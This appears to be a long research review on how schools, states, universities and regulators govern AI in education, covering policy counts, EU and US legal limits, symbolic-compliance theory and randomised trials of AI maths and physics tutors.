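Other reviews have found that states do recognise pedagogical harm. *States Agree About How Schools Should Use AI* (Mollenkamp, 2025), a news report, says that in the Center for Democracy & Technology's reading, the state documents broadly agree on three dangers: threats to privacy, weaker critical thinking and bias. The center faulted most states for overlooking deepfakes. By August 2026 half of the documents covered them, so a finding about what guidance leaves out can become outdated within a year or so. Clarence Okoh, a lawyer at Georgetown University, pointed out that none of the documents dealt with police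 surveillance in schools, including facial recognition, even though this is a data issue and the states often referred to privacy.

*What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance* (Boser and Hensley, 2026) reviews the guidance of 34 states and Puerto Rico for the Learning Agency, an American education consultancy. It finds that states typically handle privacy by telling districts to follow existing law, and leave them to work out their own rules on cheating. Its most telling example is Georgia, whose guidance refers schools to a catalogue of applications vetted for security and data privacy but not for whether they help anyone learn. The same gap let the maths chatbot through. Boser and Hensley illustrate five failings but do not count how many states share each one. They also argue that states should recommend AI products, which shapes what they count as a failing. One counterexample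 is Alabama's template, which commits a district to judging a system's effectiveness before buying it but does not define effectiveness.

### Districts and schools

Local policies deal mainly with students and cheating. Britten (2026), in *The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education*, coded publicly available documents from 122 districts and schools in 38 states, placing each on a five-level scale from encouragement of AI to prohibition:

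| Level | Approach | Share of the 122 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promotes AI and gives open access to it | 3.3% |
| 2 | Has a formal framework with approved uses | 27.9% |
| 3 | Allows AI when the teacher authorises it | 44.3% |
| 4 | Restricts AI tightly, with an emphasis on dishonesty | 17.2% |
| 5 | Prohibits AI or treats it as plagiarism | 7.4% |

Levels 4 and 5 add up to 24.6 percent, although the article's summary puts the share that restricts or prohibits AI at nearly 30 percent. More than two-thirds of the sample is at levels 3 to 5, which Britten defines mostly by permission, citation and cheating. Students are the main audience of 65 percent of the documents, and only one organisation had a policy aimed mainly at staff.

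This suggests that the critics are wrong about what local policies cover, and that districts neglect data handling. Britten reports that most of the districts the study's organisation works with had faced greater risks from employees than from students. Staff had uploaded copyrighted curriculum materials to personal chatbot accounts and shared special education plans and evaluations without removing the children's details, which a policy about student essays does not prevent.

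Britten's scale measures permissiveness, so it cannot show how much of a document deals with privacy or teaching. The article does not explain how the sample of 122 was selected or whether a second person checked the coding. About 63 percent of the districts and schools are in states that have official guidance, but only 15.6 percent of the whole sample refer to it in their own policies. This means that at most about a quarter of those in states with guidance refer to it.

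*AI Policy in Virginia Public Schools* (Senechal, Simmons and colleagues, 2026) compared ten districts for the Metropolitan Educational Research Consortium at Virginia Commonwealth University. VCU News' *How are AI use and policy changing in schools?* reports that six of them had no policy that explicitly referred to AI, and the other four had only some wording on it. Where rules existed, they mostly concerned student use and academic integrity, and two of the ten districts covered teachers' use. Most had not changed their data privacy arrangements to deal with AI, which goes against the charge that AI governance in education focuses on legal compliance, though ten districts are too few to represent the whole state.

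Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Already in Virginia's Classrooms. The Rulebook Is Still Being Written*, examined 50 of Virginia's 131 school divisions (districts): the 15 largest and 35 others chosen at random. Nineteen had a formal AI policy and 27 had published guidelines. Only two of the 23 rural divisions had a policy. The most consistent theme in the documents was that AI should support teachers and not replace them. Gloucester County, for instance, ruled that AI "may not replace licensed educators' professional judgment or classroom instruction". Concerns about privacy and academic integrity accompanied almost every discussion of AI.

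These results are preliminary, and the researchers saw only what divisions had put online, so they may have missed guidance on staff portals. A policy can also say that it protects teachers' judgment without setting out how. The researchers found AI training for teachers in eight of the 19 divisions with a policy.

### Universities

*Wording Matters* (Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger count, of university policies, and measures how often they mention a rule separately from how much space they give it. The researchers collected 694 documents from 101 highly ranked American universities, read 150 of them by hand and identified nine recurring rules. AI agents then searched all 694 documents for passages that expressed each rule. One researcher checked a sample of 320 passages and confirmed 331 of the 342 labels the agents had given them.

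| Rule for students | Universities (of 101) | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the instructor before using AI | 101 | 2,508 |
| Disclose AI use | 96 | 1,841 |
| Take responsibility for errors or bias in AI output | 98 | 1,420 |
| Keep confidential information out of AI tools | 92 | 1,344 |
| Use AI only for specified purposes | 91 | 1,121 |
| Do not use AI to generate content | 91 | 990 |
| Submit only your own work | 93 | 831 |
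| Expect penalties for unacceptable use | 87 | 827 |
| Do not pass off AI content as your own | 77 | 329 |

Confidentiality comes up at 92 of the 101 universities but accounts for 12 percent of the rules the agents found. Most of the other rules deal with permission, authorship and disclosure. The percentage is a rough measure of how much space the rules give to confidentiality, because it counts passages, and a passage may be a sentence or a paragraph.

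The confidentiality rule also governs student conduct, since it restricts what students may type into a chatbot and does not limit what the university does with their data. Mehreen and colleagues could not have found such limits, because they collected only documents that set boundaries for students' use of generative AI and excluded general teaching policies. Their figures therefore cannot show how much universities have written about teaching with AI, or about tools such as early-alert scores.

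*Beyond Detection* (Díaz, Linio and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, reached a very different figure for data protection. It coded 91 university policies, 75 of them American. Only 13, or 14 percent, addressed data protection or confidentiality, which the researchers called a worrying gap, while 73 percent addressed pedagogy. These figures suggest nearly the opposite of the criticism that current governance focuses on legal compliance and leaves out pedagogy.

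Much of the difference between 14 percent and the 91 percent of universities in the larger study probably comes from the unit of counting. Díaz and colleagues had about one policy for each university. Mehreen and colleagues had a median of six documents, from teaching centres, provosts' offices and academic departments, and one sentence in any of them was enough to count the university. The 14 percent is therefore closer to what a student finds on opening the main policy, while the 91 percent is closer to what the university has published anywhere.

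The 73 percent figure may also overstate how much the policies deal with teaching. Díaz and colleagues used an existing framework that sorts policy into pedagogy, governance and operations, and they describe the pattern they found as a response to curricular and academic-integrity concerns. A rule about whether students may use ChatGPT in an essay could therefore count as pedagogy, even if it doesn't change the teaching. Only three of the 91 policies addressed checking AI output for errors, which students have to do to learn anything reliable from it. After universities with their own framework, the largest group (28 percent) took no substantive position and left the decision to individual instructors.

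Earlier counts found the same delegation to instructors. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of Australian universities, cites one review of 343 universities in five countries that found widespread discretion for instructors, and another of 116 American research universities, many of which encouraged generative AI but left its use to teaching staff. Two universities coded identically in such a review could still treat the same student differently, and the study objects that all such catalogues record which policies exist without testing what readers would conclude from them about the same disputed case.

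### Beyond the American pattern

*AI Education Policy* compares school guidance on AI in the United States and the United Kingdom, using repeated rounds of qualitative coding to identify recurring themes. American state documents tended to present AI in terms of innovation, readiness for work and institutional responsibility, and often raised concerns about plagiarism. British guidance, influenced by the GDPR, more consistently treated AI as a matter of safeguarding, child protection and data governance. The comparison supports only a general impression, because the themes are preliminary and come without counts, and the American documents date from 2023 and 2024. It suggests that the criticism of governance as too focused on legal compliance fits Britain better than the United States. Even in Britain, safeguarding covers more than data, and England's product safety standards now address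 effects on pupils' thinking and emotions.

*Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* examined Ghana's national AI strategy for 2025 to 2035 on six components: the purpose of the policy; teachers' agency and training; curriculum, pedagogy and assessment; language and culture; protection of learners; and participation in governance. The researchers asked at least five questions under each and met weekly for about six weeks to compare their coding. Education is the first of the strategy's eight pillars, but the strategy treats it mainly as a way to supply workers, with a target of training more than a million "AI-ready youth" by 2033. It gives no guidance on how students should disclose AI help or how teachers should grade work produced with it. It treats Ghanaian languages as data for building AI systems and does not explain how AI could help a child whose home language differs from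 the language of the classroom.

This is evidence that governance can leave out pedagogy without concentrating on data, since the researchers judged the protection of learners underdeveloped too. But it is only one document, and a national strategy wouldn't be expected to contain grading rules. The researchers, most of whom work in Ghanaian education, also built the framework themselves, so the gaps they report are measured against what they think an education policy should contain.

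### Who has to act

Most of what American states have written about teaching is advice, whereas the federal privacy laws FERPA and COPPA bind schools and companies regardless of what a state publishes. The criticism that governance of AI in education focuses on legal compliance is therefore stronger than the counts of mentions suggest if it is judged by what is binding.

In 2025 the Illinois legislature told the state board of education to write AI guidance that would preserve the human relationships essential to teaching. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2026) accordingly rests on the premise that "the teacher-student interaction is the centerpiece of teaching and learning". It sets out cases for different age groups, warns that students may use chatbots as personal counsellors, and notes that early-warning systems can disguise bias. So official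 guidance can address relationships. But the law required the board to write the guidance, and the board describes it as a resource for school districts, so a district could review its chatbot contract for privacy and never read the guidance without breaking any rule in it.

Education Week counted at least seven states with laws that require districts to develop AI policies. The Education Commission of the States' *State Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidelines* (2026) cites Arkansas, where a 2025 act requires public bodies, including school districts, to establish AI policies. Britten reports that such mandates produce local policies more reliably than advice does, but gives no figures. A law that requires a policy also leaves its content open unless it specifies that content.

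A new Virginia law requires each school board to "establish, implement, and enforce" AI policies consistent with state guidance, which the education department has not yet written. It also requires any AI system approved for teaching to give teachers transcripts of students' conversations with it, and to let staff monitor its use through dashboards, automated alerts and audit logs. A teacher could use the transcripts to see whether a child is thinking or just collecting answers, but the provision also means that the school holds much more data about the child.

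Researchers have rarely measured directly how binding AI policies in education are. Lee and colleagues came closest when they scored 16 Virginia school divisions on eight themes. Each theme received one mark from 0 to 4 for how strongly the division enforces it and another for how thoroughly the division explains it. Even strictly worded rules may not bind anyone in practice. The university teachers Mehreen and colleagues interviewed had no reliable way to check whether students were following the rules on AI.

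### Whether the policies reach teachers

These counts all cover documents, and many teachers have never received one. Gallup (2026) and the Walton Family Foundation surveyed 2,069 American public school teachers from a nationally representative panel in February and March 2026. They defined formal guidance as written policies or official guidance, and informal guidance as conversations or shared norms. According to Semafor's *Teachers aren't getting formal guidance on AI, poll finds* (2026), 18 percent of teachers had received formal guidance from administrators, nearly half had received some informal guidance, and 34 percent had received none.

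Guidance is most often missing for the uses most likely to affect learning. On one-to-one instruction or tutoring, 69 percent of teachers had no guidance of any kind, and K-12 Dive reports nearly 60 percent for grading and feedback. For each task Gallup asked about, fewer than one in ten teachers had formal guidance. These are teachers' own reports, so some may have a policy they never noticed, but such a policy would affect their teaching about as little as having none.

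Principals report more rules than this. In an early RAND survey, 18 percent said that their school or district provided guidance on AI, with 13 percent in the poorest schools and 25 percent in the least poor. By spring 2025, 45 percent said they had policies, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026). Staff may still find a policy unclear even if their principal knows about it. *Schools' AI Policies Are Still Not Clear to Teachers and Students* (Langreo, 2025) reports that 60 percent of 990 surveyed teachers, principals and district administrators disagreed that their district had made its AI policies clear to them. In a 2026 Common Sense Media survey of 1,017 American teenagers, 35 percent did not understand their school's rules on AI.

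Teachers have found their own ways to cope with the uncertainty. One special education teacher interviewed for *Relief or displacement?* (2025) used AI only through a school account, to be able to show the district everything if it ever asked. Another teacher was at first unsure whether MagicSchool, an AI product their school had introduced, was legitimate.

Schools sometimes adopt AI before they have rules for it. In August 2025 the school board of Miami-Dade County, the third-largest district in the United States, told its superintendent to draw up AI guidance for teachers. A year later Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year*, could find no public guidance, though the district had meanwhile given its high school students and teachers access to Google's Gemini.

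*The State of AI in District of Columbia LEAs* (2026), a report from OSSE, Washington, DC's education office, found that 45 percent of the organisations that run the city's public schools had written AI guidance for staff and 34 percent had it for students. When OSSE asked them to rank the kinds of help it could offer, they put model policies on using AI in teaching first and model policies on data privacy second.

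## Legal and institutional explanations for the focus on compliance

Schools may ask first for help with teaching, as those in Washington, DC, did, but the rules that bind them deal mostly with data and AI as a product. One explanation is that the legislatures that wrote the best-known rules have little power over teaching.

### Limits on EU and federal power

Article 165 of the *Treaty on the functioning of the European Union*, one of the EU's two founding treaties, leaves member states responsible for "the content of teaching and the organisation of education systems". The EU may pay for cooperation and issue recommendations, but the article rules out harmonising national education laws.

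The EU regulates AI in schools under its powers over data protection and the single market rather than education. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) cites two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union: Article 16, which covers data protection, and Article 114, which lets the EU align national laws to build a single market. The 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, cites only Article 114. Colonna (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED)*, a legal analysis of the AI Act in universities, points out that the Act's first stated aim is to improve how the internal market works. The Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, but its aims do not include improving teaching.

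European governments are aware of what a focus on compliance leaves out. In April 2026 they agreed the text of the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council conclusions on teachers in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), and their ministers approved it the following month. The ministers warn that dependence on AI tools may gradually undermine critical thinking and that excessive screen use may hinder young learners' concentration, and they want pedagogical purpose to guide decisions about AI in education. But the document only "invites" member states and the Commission to act. The Commission's revised guidelines for teachers on AI and data are also non-binding, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

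In the United States, a statute dating from 1970 limits federal control over teaching. It denies federal officials any authority under education programmes to exercise "direction, supervision, or control" over a school's curriculum or its choice of textbooks and other instructional materials (govinfo, *Title 20—Education*). Several other laws contain similar bans, and in 2017 President Trump ordered the education secretary to check the department's regulations and guidance against them. The 1970 Act does, however, include FERPA, which attaches a condition about student records to federal school funding.

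These limits explain the form of EU and federal rules, but they allow more than critics or legislators usually suggest. Congress could change its statute by an ordinary vote, whereas changing Article 165 would require the agreement of every member state. Some federal law already deals with results. For example, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 requires schools that receive certain improvement funds to spend them on methods supported by evidence, but lets states and districts choose the methods.

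The EU may not harmonise national education law, but it can make product rules that affect schools, as the AI Act does by classing exam monitoring as high-risk. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) argues that the EU now uses its market powers to build public aims, especially fundamental rights, into the market itself. The Court of Justice limited these powers in 2000, in a case about tobacco advertising. The treaty excluded harmonisation of health law in much the same words as it does for education. The judges accepted that a market rule may affect health, but held that the EU may not use its market powers to get round the exclusion, and they annulled the advertising ban. By that reasoning, a rule requiring edtech vendors to publish evidence of learning gains would have a fair chance of surviving, since it concerns what sellers tell buyers, while a rule on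 how many hints a maths chatbot may give probably would not.

A lack of power also cannot explain why governments with authority over schools have made few binding rules for edtech. The British government controls the national curriculum in England and could pass an edtech law with Parliament's agreement, but in 2022 it had neither such a law nor binding standards for buying edtech. American states have authority over their schools but have mostly issued advice. *Governing AI in Education* (Chumachenko, Fitz-Gerald and colleagues), a comparison of international instruments, cites an OECD review which found that most jurisdictions in 2024 relied on non-binding guidance for generative AI, and that only a minority had proposed regulation specific to education.

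The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, offers a small test of how much Article 165 matters, because the article does not bind it. Its *Terms of reference of the Committee of Experts* (2025) requires a committee on AI and education to deliver a European framework for evaluating educational technologies and a proposal for a legal instrument on AI in education, both by 31 December 2026. The Council of Europe has therefore taken up the subject, but on a modest scale, with 15 reimbursed members, two two-day meetings a year and a plenary budget of 57,000 euros a year. The legal deliverable is a proposal to develop a draft, several steps short of a binding rule.

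### Rules and regulators that already existed

When ChatGPT came out, the GDPR had already applied for four and a half years. Data protection had regulators who could issue fines, a standard risk assessment, and a trained officer in every state school in the UK. A head teacher who was unsure about a chatbot could ask that officer to assess it, but no officer in the school was responsible for finding out how the chatbot affected learning. Italy used the GDPR to block ChatGPT only four months after its release, although legislators had not written the law with chatbots in mind.

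In *New approaches to data stewardship in education*, Taylor, a former chair of Ofqual, England's exam regulator, traces data protection law to worries about early databases, when the main danger was that an organisation would use records for a purpose nobody had agreed to. Taylor thinks the danger has since changed. A company may be entitled to use pupils' data to "improve its services", which could mean a better email layout or software that reads children's essays and notes what time they do their homework. Both uses can be lawful, and checking that the purpose is lawful does not show whether either use harms children. In *Rethinking Education Governance in the Age of AI*, Pesek (2026) makes a related argument about school governance in general. Systems that divide authority between a ministry and local teachers assume that technology only assists them, but a few distant companies make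 the decisions that determine how AI tutors affect lessons. Both arguments are conceptual, and neither author measured how regulators behave.

Universities provide better evidence for the inheritance explanation, which holds that institutions base their AI policies on the rules they already have. Universities, with their plagiarism procedures, wrote AI policies about authorship, while British school guidance, written under the GDPR, leans towards data and safeguarding. The inheritance explanation predicts this difference, which a simple preference for privacy would not produce.

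Professional training may also help explain the focus on compliance. Archibald (2025), a lawyer who has also worked in a school and as a data protection officer, observes in *Building bridges in edtech* that specialists in AI governance concentrate on privacy violations and biased algorithms, while educators worry about learning and social development. One example is parents who notice that a machine wrote the school's email and wonder why they did not merit a personal one, a harm that a conventional risk assessment may overlook. This is one practitioner's impression, but a school that gives the risk assessment to its data protection officer will naturally get one that focuses on data protection.

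Inherited rules explain the first response to generative AI better than they explain the four years that followed. Governments can create new duties, as the EU did in the AI Act and England did in its product safety standards, so the slow pace elsewhere must have another explanation.

### What a school can check

When a school buys a chatbot, it can check the contract that day for a clause forbidding the company to train models on pupils' conversations. To find out whether the chatbot helps pupils learn algebra, the school needs a similar class without the chatbot, a test that both classes take unaided, and at least a term. Few heads of maths have the time, and one school's classes are usually too small to show a modest effect.

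Tools for checking AI cluster in some areas. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* counted 938 entries in an OECD catalogue in July 2025, most of them concerned with transparency, fairness or robustness. Far fewer deal with explaining a system's decisions or with its environmental impact. The paper concludes that tools exist for "what is easiest or most demanded", but leaves open whether ease or demand matters more. Regulators ask for bias audits, so the supply of these audits may follow the law instead of shaping it. The catalogue covers AI in general and has no category for effects on learning.

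Chumachenko and colleagues coded documents from bodies including UNESCO, the OECD, UNICEF and the EU against a fixed list of policy dimensions, and found a persistent lack of education-specific indicators for monitoring. A ministry that wanted to regulate AI's effects on learning would therefore have no agreed measure to write into its rules.

Regulators elsewhere have acted despite the difficulty of measurement, though. Taylor compares educational AI with medicines, which nobody can judge by looking at them, so governments made manufacturers produce evidence in a set form before sale. Researchers can measure learning too. A 2019 review for the Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that funds trials in schools, estimated that children who use technology make around two to three months of extra progress on average, with huge variation in the evidence. The obstacle is largely a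 matter of who pays, because measuring an effect on learning is expensive for one school and much cheaper per pupil when a ministry or vendor does it once for everyone.

Contrasting checkable contract clauses with uncheckable social and pedagogical effects also makes the clauses seem easier to check than they are. A school can verify that a promise is in the contract, but verifying that the company keeps it requires testing the company's systems, which the EDDS Institute's auditors did but a school cannot do.

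### Symbolic compliance

Sociologists of law have studied what happens when documents are treated as evidence of good conduct. Lauren Edelman developed the main theory from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not define precisely what employers had to do. Companies responded with grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations. Some of these protected employees and others changed very little, but managers and their lawyers came to treat the procedures themselves as compliance, and courts then began to do the same. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law is supposed to regulate end up determining what it means.

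The evidence for the theory comes from court records. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues) describes how companies came to treat grievance procedures and similar structures as signs of lawful conduct before judges did. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analysed a representative sample of federal opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. Employers were much more likely to win when judges inferred fair treatment from the existence of such structures without examining whether they worked. This association may partly reflect weak claims that judges needed little reason to dismiss. The sample also excludes disputes settled out of court, because they produced no opinions.

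Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied the theory to technology companies. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) argues that trainings, audits and paper trails now stand in for actual protection. It draws on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and vendors' executives, as well as product demonstrations and industry literature. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) adds privacy policies and impact assessments to Waldman's list of substitutes. The DPIA, a type of impact assessment, is the document European schools rely on most. Waldman's later book, *Industry Unbound*, is based on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and observation. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, stresses that many of the privacy staff in the book were well trained and meant well. Their employers limited what they could influence and turned their work towards the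 company's aims, so the process can happen without bad faith.

Waldman's evidence shows how the process works inside the companies studied, but not how common it is. Real compliance is also hard to define under the theory if companies largely determine what the law means. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar whose firm sells privacy training, wrote in TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview* that many privacy rules and programmes are generally a good thing, though he accepted that the critique has force. His view is reasonable despite his commercial interest in it, because training that changes nothing about a product may still stop an employee from emailing a class list to the wrong address.

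The accounting scholar Michael Power described a related problem in British public services in *The Audit Society* (1997). As governments in the 1980s and 1990s handed services to semi-independent bodies, audits spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local councils. Auditors could not judge surgery or teaching directly, so they examined each organisation's own quality controls. Power saw two typical results. Some organisations kept the audit apart from the real work by having a small office produce the paperwork, while others reorganised the work to leave a trail for auditors. He relies on a broad reading of audit practice and official documents and does not measure how often either result occurred, so the book is better at describing the mechanism than at showing how widespread it was.

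Suppose a university that uses AI to grade essays has to show that a human oversees the grading, so it keeps a log in which lecturers tick a box beside each grade. Under Edelman's theory, a court or regulator might in time accept the log as proof of oversight. Under Power's, ticking boxes would take up time that lecturers used to spend reading essays. Colonna sees this danger in the AI Act. Most providers of high-risk educational systems will assess their own conformity, because outside assessment is required only where biometric data are involved, and many will follow technical standards that contain little about education. Colonna warns that the fundamental rights impact assessment could become a "procedural checkbox", because universities lack the expertise to judge the risks and have no method for assessing effects on teaching relationships.

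This remains a forecast because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. There is still little direct evidence of symbolic compliance in educational AI. The EDDS Institute's audits fit the theory well but cannot show how common such compliance is.

### Schools that answer for what they cannot see

The incentives behind compliance paperwork are clearest in England. *Who controls children's education data?* (2022), a study of British law and practice, drew on legal analysis, 36 expert interviews and a discussion among 26 stakeholders. The interviewees included head teachers, governors, data protection officers, union staff, campaigners and academics.

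The study compares two ways of controlling data about the same children. Researchers apply for records from the government's National Pupil Database under the "Five Safes" framework, which vets the people, the project, the place where they work, the data and the results. In principle, they see only records without names, in a secure setting. An edtech company hired by a school receives names, clicks and answers throughout the day under ordinary data protection law, with much less supervision. The study calls it a paradox that the less revealing data are more strictly controlled.

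Under the stricter system, the Department for Education still shared data with outside bodies 467 times between 2018 and 2021, and about a quarter of these shares went to companies. Some included full names or pupil numbers that were sent directly to the recipient's own computers.

The greater liability usually falls on the school, because it is the data controller. To fulfil this role properly, a school must know what data the vendor collects, why, and with whom it shares the data. The study found that schools often lack the expertise and money to find out. Even lawyers can find large vendors' operations hard to understand. The study also found that schools often rely on the vendor's wording for the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), so the school signs a risk assessment largely written by the company selling the product.

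Schools have a reason to accept this because they get a document showing that they took care, and vendors because they keep control of how the law applies to their products and avoid negotiating with thousands of schools one at a time. A school that refused the vendor's wording would have to write its own without the necessary facts, or give up a product that neighbouring schools already use. Archibald reports that staff often cannot say why they need a particular product, except that they feel every other school has it.

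The law is also hard to apply because a company's legal role can change during a lesson, and few teachers would notice. If a geography teacher opens Google Maps from Google Classroom, Google may become a controller in its own right for the extra service, and the school's usual legal justification no longer covers the data.

Stronger enforcement might have changed these incentives. The ICO audited 11 groups of schools in 2018 and 2019, with their consent, and found poor compliance. It could also audit schools and edtech companies without their consent but had never done so by the time of the study, although it had used that power on the education department. In *Call for a new data governance structure for datafied childhood*, Zhao proposes that groups of schools hand the checking to an independent trust whose trustees include parents and teachers. Very few such trusts exist, and Zhao does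 not settle who would be liable if something went wrong.

The study has limits. Its interviewees were mostly people who work for schools or campaign for children, and the list includes no edtech company. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, helped to fund it. The study also reports that Google "was found" in 2020 to have used school data for its own commercial purposes, citing a court case in New Mexico, but according to Taylor, the court at first dismissed that case and Google later settled without admitting any breach. The findings about schools' weak position do not depend on this example, and the EDDS Institute's audits three years later suggest that the problem persisted.

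The study complicates the critics' charge that schools are too absorbed in data protection, because English schools were very poorly equipped for it. They had paperwork about data, but they protected data too little and gave too little attention to teaching.

### The case for putting compliance first

One argument for the current approach is that regulators can enforce data protection law, as the Swedish and Danish authorities did against municipalities. No comparable body can order a school to stop using software that makes pupils less willing to attempt a problem alone. But the power to enforce matters only if regulators use it, and the ICO's record on edtech up to 2022 is poor. Enforceability is therefore a good reason to keep data protection law, but a weaker reason to rely on it for protection.

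Data protection also addresses harms that have already happened. In November 2022 the ICO reprimanded the Department for Education because betting companies had been able to use a national database of learners' records to check customers' ages. Criminals have also locked schools' files and demanded money in ransomware attacks. A ministry with a limited budget can reasonably deal with these known dangers before suspected ones.

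Which harms have been proven depends on who has investigated. The ICO could establish the betting companies' access because investigating such things is its job. After Becta closed, nobody in Britain had the equivalent job for classroom technology. A shortage of proven harms to learning would be reassuring only if someone had looked for them as carefully.

The strongest part of the defence is its objection to vague duties. Suppose the law required schools to use only AI that "supports healthy relationships between teachers and pupils". A head teacher would not know what to do differently, and an inspector could not tell whether the school had complied. Vendors would offer a certificate, and schools would buy it. Edelman's theory predicts this outcome, since it holds that American employers could define compliance for themselves partly because the Civil Rights Act was so ambiguous. Critics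 who fault data protection law for producing symbolic compliance should expect a broad duty about social effects to produce even more of it.

Someone would also have to carry out any extra duties. Colonna argues that human oversight under the AI Act will fall largely on teachers, who may lack the training to understand a system or the authority to overrule it, and who are likely to be blamed when it fails. Checking an automated grader properly could take as long as marking by hand. A duty to monitor relationships could add to this work and leave teachers less time for the pupils it was meant to help.

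Leaving teaching out of the law also protects teachers' independence. Article 165 and the American statute exist because people feared that a distant government would tell teachers what to teach. A legal test of good AI pedagogy would have to define good pedagogy, and experienced teachers disagree about what that is. This is a serious argument for restraint, but it assumes that teachers make the decisions when governments do not. The American ban stops a federal official from choosing a school's instructional materials, but it doesn't stop a supplier from adding an AI tutor to software the school already uses. Colonna makes the same complaint about the AI Act, which leaves companies' engineers to decide how to turn broad principles into working features.

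The argument from vagueness is strong only against vague duties. Several existing rules protect more than data and are easy to understand, such as the EU's ban on emotion recognition, New York City's ban on generative AI for younger pupils and Virginia's requirement for chatbot transcripts. Each may be unwise, but a school can tell whether it is complying. A duty on vendors to publish a controlled comparison of pupils with and without the product would be similarly clear, and vendors, who profit from the sale, would bear the cost.

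Data protection law uses many broad terms, such as "fair", "necessary" and "high risk". Regulators clarified them over years of guidance and decisions, and a law about learning effects could develop in the same way. It would need a regulator with enough staff and expertise. Most of Europe has such a regulator for data protection but not for education technology.

The defence of compliance shows that schools need data protection and that a general duty to prevent social harm would probably create more paperwork, but not that everything else should wait until compliance is done. These studies did not measure whether time spent on data protection impact assessments takes time away from thinking about teaching. In most schools different people do the two jobs, so a maths department could compare two classes while the data protection officer reads the contract.

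## Controlled experiments on how AI changes learning

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lot which students get an AI tool. The groups then differ only by chance at the start, so researchers can attribute a clear gap in later scores to the tool. In some trials, students with AI learned less than classmates who had only a textbook, and in others they learned more. Researchers usually report such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would lift a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

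The main worry is cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?*, point out that calculators and diagrams help when the effort they save goes into harder thinking. Offloading does harm when the tool takes over the reasoning and nothing replaces it. Students also tend to remember more when studying is somewhat hard, for instance when they recall a method from memory instead of rereading it, though they often mistake the difficulty for failure.

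### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered around 15 percent of the term's curriculum. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, the students practised alone, and then they sat an exam without books, notes or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems.

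Only the practice period differed between classes, which the researchers assigned to three groups:

- The control group had the textbook and course notes.
- The GPT Base group also had a laptop with a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.
- The GPT Tutor group had the same chat window and the same model, with longer instructions behind it.

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* includes the prompts, the hidden instructions given to the model. The GPT Base prompt tells the model to tutor the student through the problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully. The GPT Tutor prompt adds the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. It tells the model to ask what the student has tried, to give as little help as possible at first, and never to provide the full solution. When students asked for the answer, GPT Base typically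 gave one, while GPT Tutor typically asked where they were stuck.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 14 points higher | 5 points lower |
| GPT Tutor | 36 points higher | No detectable difference |

In relative terms, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and cut exam scores by 17 percent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent and left exam scores unchanged. Its hints prevented the harm but did not produce any measurable learning beyond what a textbook offered. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have thought both tools were very successful. Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor believed they had done better on the exam than they had.

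Bastani and colleagues think GPT Base more likely did harm because students copied its answers than because it taught them bad maths, although it solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time. On problems where GPT Base often made logical errors, students did worse in practice, but there was no sign that the errors carried over to the matching exam question. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, although high school students should catch arithmetic errors more easily. Students' most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer. This evidence is indirect, but it is all consistent with students copying without reading.

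The study covered one school, and students took the exam minutes after practising. It therefore measured what they learned in a single session, not how much maths they knew at the end of the year.

### Trials in which students learned more

Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard tested a tutor, also built on GPT-4, in an introductory physics course with 194 students. Each student took one lesson with the tutor and another in class. The class was a demanding comparison, because Kestin teaches by active learning, in which students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. KQED reports that the team instructed the tutor to write no more than a few sentences at a time, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try before it gave an answer. According to Favero and colleagues' 2025 paper, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But they were all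 Harvard students, the tutor was built for their course, and they were tested straight after the lessons.

The World Bank ran a trial in public secondary schools in Edo State, Nigeria, where teaching is scarcer. For six weeks, first-year senior secondary students used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, in after-school English sessions guided by teachers. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* reports that the programme raised scores by 0.31 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and by 0.23 on the English part alone. The control group did not get extra lessons without AI, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from six more weeks of supervised English. It is still good evidence for the programme as a whole, which is what a ministry would be paying for.

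AI can also help students who never use it. In the trial reported in *Tutor CoPilot* (2025), a language model advised human tutors during online sessions with children from underserved communities. More than 700 tutors and 1,000 students took part. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a maths topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors.

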